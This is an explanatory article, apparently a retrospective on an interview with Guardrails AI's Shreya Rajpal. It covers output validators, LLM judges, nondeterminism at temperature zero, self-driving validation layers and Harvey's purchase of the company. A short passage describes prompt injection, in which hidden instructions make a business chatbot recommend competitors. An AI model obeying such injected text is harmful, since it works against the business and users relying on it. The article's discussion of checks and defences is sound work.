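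Whether a model can stand in for those people depends heavily on the task. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human judgements in 20 datasets. Some models were reliable on some tasks, but agreement varied greatly with the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges.

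Checking whether a summary is faithful, the case Rajpal raised, can be particularly difficult. For *FaithBench* (2025), Bao, Li and colleagues had experts label errors in summaries written by ten models. Even the best automatic detectors were right only about half the time. The researchers chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so a validator should do better on ordinary ones. But developers most need a second opinion when detectors disagree, and another detector of the same kind may not provide a good one.

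Newer judges can also look things up. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, favours guardrails that can use tools such as web search. A search could help a validator check a claim about a recent event, but not judge a subjective quality such as humour. Pakzad also argues that guardrails need the same scrutiny as the models they check, with tests designed for the particular language and setting.

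In February 2025, Guardrails AI began publishing an index, announced in *guardrails-ai*, that compares the performance and speed of 24 guardrails in six categories. The index can help developers choose which validators to try first, but they have to measure the error rates in the calculation above on their own outputs.

### From the Guardrails Hub to PyPI

swyx asked whether one Guardrails project could import checks from another, and suggested this could lead to a package manager for reusable components. Rajpal thought combining checks should be straightforward. In an application that makes several calls to a model, each call could have its own specification, and one of the first community projects already worked this way.

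Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (15 February 2024) introduced the Guardrails Hub, where developers could find, install and share validators. The Hub was close to what swyx had described nine months earlier. Version 0.4 of the library moved the validators from the main package to the Hub, so users could install only the ones they needed. Version 0.6 required a Guardrails token to use any of them, and the company also applied this rule to earlier versions back to 0.4.

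Using shared checks also meant running other people's code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a critical vulnerability in the Hub's installer in versions up to 0.6.7. The installer ran a script named in the package's description without checking it properly, so anyone able to publish a malicious validator could run code on the computer of anyone who installed it.

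Guardrails AI retired the Hub's installation system in 2026. Its *Migrating to 0.11.0* directs users to install validators from PyPI as ordinary Python packages, with no token. The validators keep their registered names, so existing RAIL specifications still work, but Python code must import them from a new location. The company also announced the end of its free servers for validators that use models. Developers must now run those models on their own machines or provide their own server.

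The migration guide gives the deadline for both the Hub's registry and the servers as 6 August 2026, but AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a conference organiser's profile based on company sources checked on 28 August, gives 25 August. The company may have granted a late extension, but its page on remote validation still gave 6 August in October, so that date is better supported. Neither date proves when the servers went offline. By November, Guardrails AI's *Introduction* had new users install validators from PyPI.

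Code installed from a public index can still be malicious. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails library itself on PyPI, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The company found no evidence that the attacker had taken user data through its systems, but advised anyone who had installed that version to replace every password and access key accessible from the affected computer.

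## Self-driving cars and AI agents: why Rajpal expected checks to stay necessary

Fanelli was building an agent for his own firm and asked Rajpal how Guardrails might work with it. She found agents powerful but hard to control, and explained her approach by analogy with self-driving cars. Drive.ai's cars combined learned components with more predictable ones, and engineers placed guarantees at the boundaries between the two.

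### The lesson from Drive.ai

Rajpal explained this more clearly on The Cognitive Revolution. In the systems she knew, a deep-learning model handled perception, turning sensor data into a description of the road. A largely rule-based system used that description to decide what the car should do. Even perfect rules produce a bad decision when the description is wrong, so the connection between the two systems has to be designed to handle perception errors.

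Suppose the perception model detects a cyclist 20 metres ahead, and a tenth of a second later outputs an empty road. A check at the boundary can reject the new output because a cyclist can't vanish that quickly. The check doesn't depend on how the model works or why it failed.

Drive.ai also understood a car's surroundings better by combining cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rajpal saw this as a form of verification because one sensor can reveal another's mistake. In Guardrails, the language model takes the place of the perception model, and the software that uses its output that of the driving rules.

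### How companies build driving systems now

The industry has since moved towards end-to-end learning, in which engineers train the whole system together, from sensor data to the car's movements. Tesla replaced its modular code with a system of this kind. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, found modules easier to debug but said "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In one of his examples, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a car could avoid a puddle by swerving into an empty oncoming lane. Most drivers know when that is reasonable, but a programmer would struggle to write the rule.

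Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, objects to adding rules to a learned system. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. But he said developers can't "pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", so they have to design the learned system itself to be safe.

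Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its main model end to end but keeps a separate check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model produces a description of objects and roads that engineers can inspect, and a validation layer in the car verifies every path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI, not only rules. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA similarly pairs an end-to-end network that drives the car with a "parallel classical safety stack."

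Rajpal's description of the industry is out of date, because learned networks now make many decisions that rules made at Drive.ai. However, Waymo still has a separate check, which now runs after the model has planned a path. This design is closer to Guardrails than Drive.ai's was, because Guardrails also checks a finished output. Even Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI couldn't find details of how it works.

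People still disagree about whether the separate validation layer is necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that strict standards favour Waymo because of its long head start, and that advances in AI could still open a faster route. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that figure covers the whole system. The company doesn't report how many paths the validation layer rejects, so it's unclear from this figure how much the layer contributes.

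### What Rajpal expected better models to fix

swyx asked which limitations would still exist in a year, and which would disappear as models improved. His example was a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens at once. Rajpal was sure that models would soon handle longer inputs, respond faster and cost less to run, because researchers already had recipes for all of this. She was right about length at least: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model designed for inputs of a million tokens.

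She did not expect progress to solve three other problems. A model's output would still vary for the same input. Providers would still change models that developers relied on. Users would still supply rare inputs that neither the training data nor the developer's tests covered. She concluded that developers would keep combining language models with rules and smaller, more predictable models.

The problem with updates was already the least permanent one. Dated versions let developers postpone a change, and developers who run a downloaded model on their own computers can keep it as long as they like. Rajpal also expected providers to build in more checks of their own, and had noticed that OpenAI's models were returning valid web addresses more often. But she thought applications differed too much for a provider to anticipate every check they needed.

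### Why temperature zero gave different answers

Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score. If the score of candidate *i* is *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of choosing it is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the software takes the candidate with the highest score.

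A model set to temperature zero ought to give the same answer every time, but Rajpal told Latent Space that it didn't. In *Trust, but Verify*, she later reported running an evaluation five times at temperature zero and getting different scores, though she didn't name the model or say how much the scores varied. She stressed in the interview that temperature zero was not the same as a fixed seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices. But fixing the seed would not have solved this problem, because a model makes no random choices at temperature zero.

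Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a better explanation in September 2025. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Providers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size affects how the graphics processor splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes the finding that the main cause of these differences is varying server load. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many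 other people are using the service.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, because an early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

### Making outputs reproducible

Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs.

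The main drawback was speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the original slowdown at 61.5% and reports cutting it to an average of 34.35% in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang can also reproduce outputs at higher temperatures if the developer supplies the same seed. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

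Later projects tried to reduce the cost or cover more hardware:

| Project | Method |
|---|---|
| *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) | Fixes the order of addition within and across processors, so that splitting a model over more of them doesn't change the output |
| *LLM-42* (2026) | Generates text the fast way, then verifies it and goes back if it differs from the reproducible answer |
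| *CoRun* (2026) | Pads batches to a repeatable shape so that most of the faster kernels still work |
| *BlockLock* (2026) | Fixes the batch size and layout, and uses standard kernels |

*LLM-42* shows why providers might not want to make every answer reproducible. In one test of the earlier method, a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced its whole batch onto slower kernels, cutting output by 56%. The newer method adds work roughly in proportion to the number of requests that need reproducible answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports batch-invariant kernels with very little overhead, so the slowdown may not remain a serious obstacle.

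Rajpal had said it was impossible to guarantee a model's output even at temperature zero. This was a fair description of the services developers could use in 2023, but it was wrong about language models in general. Engineers who control how a model runs can make it return the same answer to the same input.

### Reproducible but wrong

A reproducible answer can still be wrong every time. If a deterministic model puts the cash advance rate in the field for purchases, it will do so whenever it reads that card agreement. Reproducibility helps the developer find the cause and test a correction, but retrying with the same prompt and settings produces the same mistake. To get a different answer, the developer has to change the prompt, as re-asking does, or use a different seed at a higher temperature.

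Reproducibility also doesn't show how the model will behave on an untested input. If each input has an independent probability *p* of causing a failure, *n* tests will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a developer whose 1,000 tests all pass still can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble what users will send, and Rajpal was concerned that they often won't.

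Her case for permanent checks therefore depends mainly on rare inputs, which self-driving companies agree will keep appearing. Kendall described a Wayve car meeting a road worker who was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but didn't want to step into the road. Waymo considers it "impossible to find every edge case on the road".

They draw different conclusions from this. Kendall wants a model that can reason about situations it has never seen. He thinks a car trained on unlimited data could eventually drive anywhere, but considers that approach neither affordable nor technically feasible. Waymo also wants a model that copes with new situations, but adds the validation layer in case the model doesn't.

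A separate check is useful when its rule still applies to an unfamiliar input. For example, a car should not hit a road worker, whatever the worker is carrying, and a database query should not delete customer records, however strangely the user phrased the request. But a check can only catch failures that break a stated rule, and rare inputs are more likely to cause failures that nobody anticipated. Rare inputs are therefore a good reason to keep checks, but also a reason not to rely on them completely.

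### When an agent writes its own goals

Fanelli asked whether a model could write its own specifications for Guardrails. Rajpal hadn't tried it, but saw no reason it shouldn't work, especially with a few examples in the prompt. She was more worried about what the specifications would mean, because Guardrails relies on the developer knowing what a correct output looks like. An agent creates its own subgoals as it works, so something also has to create the criteria for judging them. Rajpal called this "a little bit antithetical" to the library's approach.

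On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz gave the example of an agent that books flights. Suppose that on Wednesday 10 June a user asks to fly "next Friday", meaning the 19th, but the agent interprets it as the 12th. It writes the criterion "departs on 12 June" and finds a flight on that date. The flight passes the check because the criterion contains the same mistake. A second model might catch the error, but it might also misinterpret the request in the same way.

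Rajpal wanted a firmer check than having models check one another. For the flight, she suggested deriving constraints from the user's calendar and the available flights. Ordinary code could then detect, for example, a flight that conflicts with a meeting on 12 June or exceeds a price limit. The developer doesn't have to predict every subgoal, because these checks apply to whatever the agent eventually tries to buy. They are much less useful for a subgoal such as "choose a comfortable airline", where the model would probably have to decide what counts as comfortable.

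Waymo faces a version of this problem. It uses a separate model called the Critic to look for bad driving, because otherwise the driving model "risks 'grading its own homework'". But Waymo builds the driving model, the Critic and its simulator from the same underlying model, so they could share some blind spots. That makes the company's real-world driving data and human reviews more important.

Rajpal also thought people would hesitate to delegate work to agents without a way to verify each step. Labenz expected people to trust agents too quickly instead, because the agents usually seemed to work. He thought checks would protect people from their own carelessness. If he is right, user demand won't be enough to ensure that developers add checks.

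### Who should own the checks

Companies had begun writing plugins that connected ChatGPT to their services, and Fanelli recalled that Expedia had instructed the model not to mention other travel websites. He asked whether each company should provide its own guardrails for agents that visited its site. Rajpal didn't know who should own the guardrails and told the hosts they could cut her answer.

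The question is difficult because a check can serve one party at another's expense. Expedia may not want an agent to mention a competitor, but a traveller looking for the cheapest flight probably does. The agent's developer may have other priorities, such as avoiding legal trouble.

Rajpal was much more certain that a business shouldn't rely on instructions in a prompt. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides new instructions in text that the model reads, and the business may not notice that the model has obeyed them. She imagined a company discovering that its chatbot had been recommending competitors for months. A check on the output would catch the competitors' names, no matter who installed it.

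One workable division is for each party to control what it can enforce directly. A travel site can refuse an invalid booking, a developer can limit which tools the agent uses, and a user can set a budget. This doesn't settle whose preferences should prevail when they conflict.

### How hard production turned out to be

Near the end of the interview, Fanelli asked what would surprise people most about AI a year later. Rajpal said it would be how hard it was to put these systems into production and get consistently good results.

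Fanelli gave the example of a tool he had built that used GPT-4 to draft replies to his email. He estimated that about 20% of the drafts were ready to send, 70% needed work and 10% made no sense. The tool sometimes wished people luck with fundraising they had never mentioned, and tried to schedule calls with salespeople he didn't want to meet. Rajpal proposed a validator that would allow only actions supported by the email. Such a validator would stop the fundraising remarks but not the sales calls, because the salespeople had asked for a meeting.

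Evidence from the following years mostly supports the forecast. The agent that Lei and colleagues tested in 2024 did far worse on real business databases than on the BIRD benchmark, and the top model in the 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues was much more reliable on structure than on content. Newer models have overtaken both, so the results are better evidence about the years after the interview than about what is possible now.

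Businesses have nevertheless used agents for long and valuable tasks. Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI for lawyers, says its agents do multi-step legal work over hours or days. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, says every law firm asks "how do you know what it will do?" before using an agent on client work. Harvey has an interest in presenting this as a problem it can solve, but Weinberg's statement fits Rajpal's forecast, which was about consistency rather than whether anyone would use the technology.

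### Loops of code and tests

Rajpal was more optimistic about programming. When asked what had arrived sooner than she expected, she named systems that write code, test it and use the failures to improve it. One of her examples was AutoPR, which a contributor had built with Guardrails. When someone describes a problem on GitHub and adds the right label, AutoPR proposes a change to the code. Guardrails can check that the files exist and that the change fits them. Fanelli mentioned Wolverine, which runs a program, asks a model to fix any crash and runs it again.

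These loops suit Rajpal's approach because the computer can produce a detailed error without calling another model. Arimbur's experiment showed that returning error messages can fix many failures, but it used short Python problems, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a large program.

The result also depends on who wrote the tests. Engineers moving a program to another programming language can often reuse tests that people wrote for the old version, so the code is checked against tests the model didn't write. If the model writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both, as the agent did with the date of the flight. For example, if it wrongly assumes that every month has 30 days when calculating interest, it may write a test with the same assumption, and the code will pass.

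Even independent tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. Rajpal expected it to take time before developers could use tools like AutoPR seamlessly.

### Simulated users and the sale to Harvey

In 2025, Guardrails AI introduced Snowglobe, a product for finding failures in an agent before real users interact with it. AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*, a profile based on company sources, explains how the product works. The developer connects an agent and describes the kinds of people who will use it. Snowglobe simulates those people in multi-turn conversations with the agent, and an automated judge labels the results. The developer can save the conversations and run them again after changing the agent. Changi Airport Group used Snowglobe to test for hallucinations and toxic language.

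Waymo's experience suggests why simulating customers can be better than replaying old conversations. When engineers replay a recorded drive, the other cars don't react to anything the new software does, so Waymo also uses simulations in which they do. Similarly, a simulated customer can respond to a new answer by getting confused or asking a follow-up question, which a recorded customer can't do.

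But a simulation can miss the same strange inputs its designers did. Waymo says no amount of simulation can reproduce everything its cars encounter on the road. Snowglobe can extend a developer's tests well beyond what one person would write, but real users will still find cases the tests don't cover. Guardrails AI continued to offer validators that run while an application is in use.

Harvey announced on 9 September 2026 that it had bought Guardrails AI, and that Rajpal, co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team would join Harvey to work on testing and controlling its agents. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, confirmed the purchase the next day. Neither announcement gave a price. Harvey said developers were downloading the Guardrails library more than 250,000 times a month, though downloads don't measure how many people used it.

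In Harvey's announcement, Rajpal said the hard part of releasing an AI system was "knowing how it behaves on the inputs nobody thought to test". She did not mention changing models or outputs that varied from one run to the next, which she had also cited in 2023.
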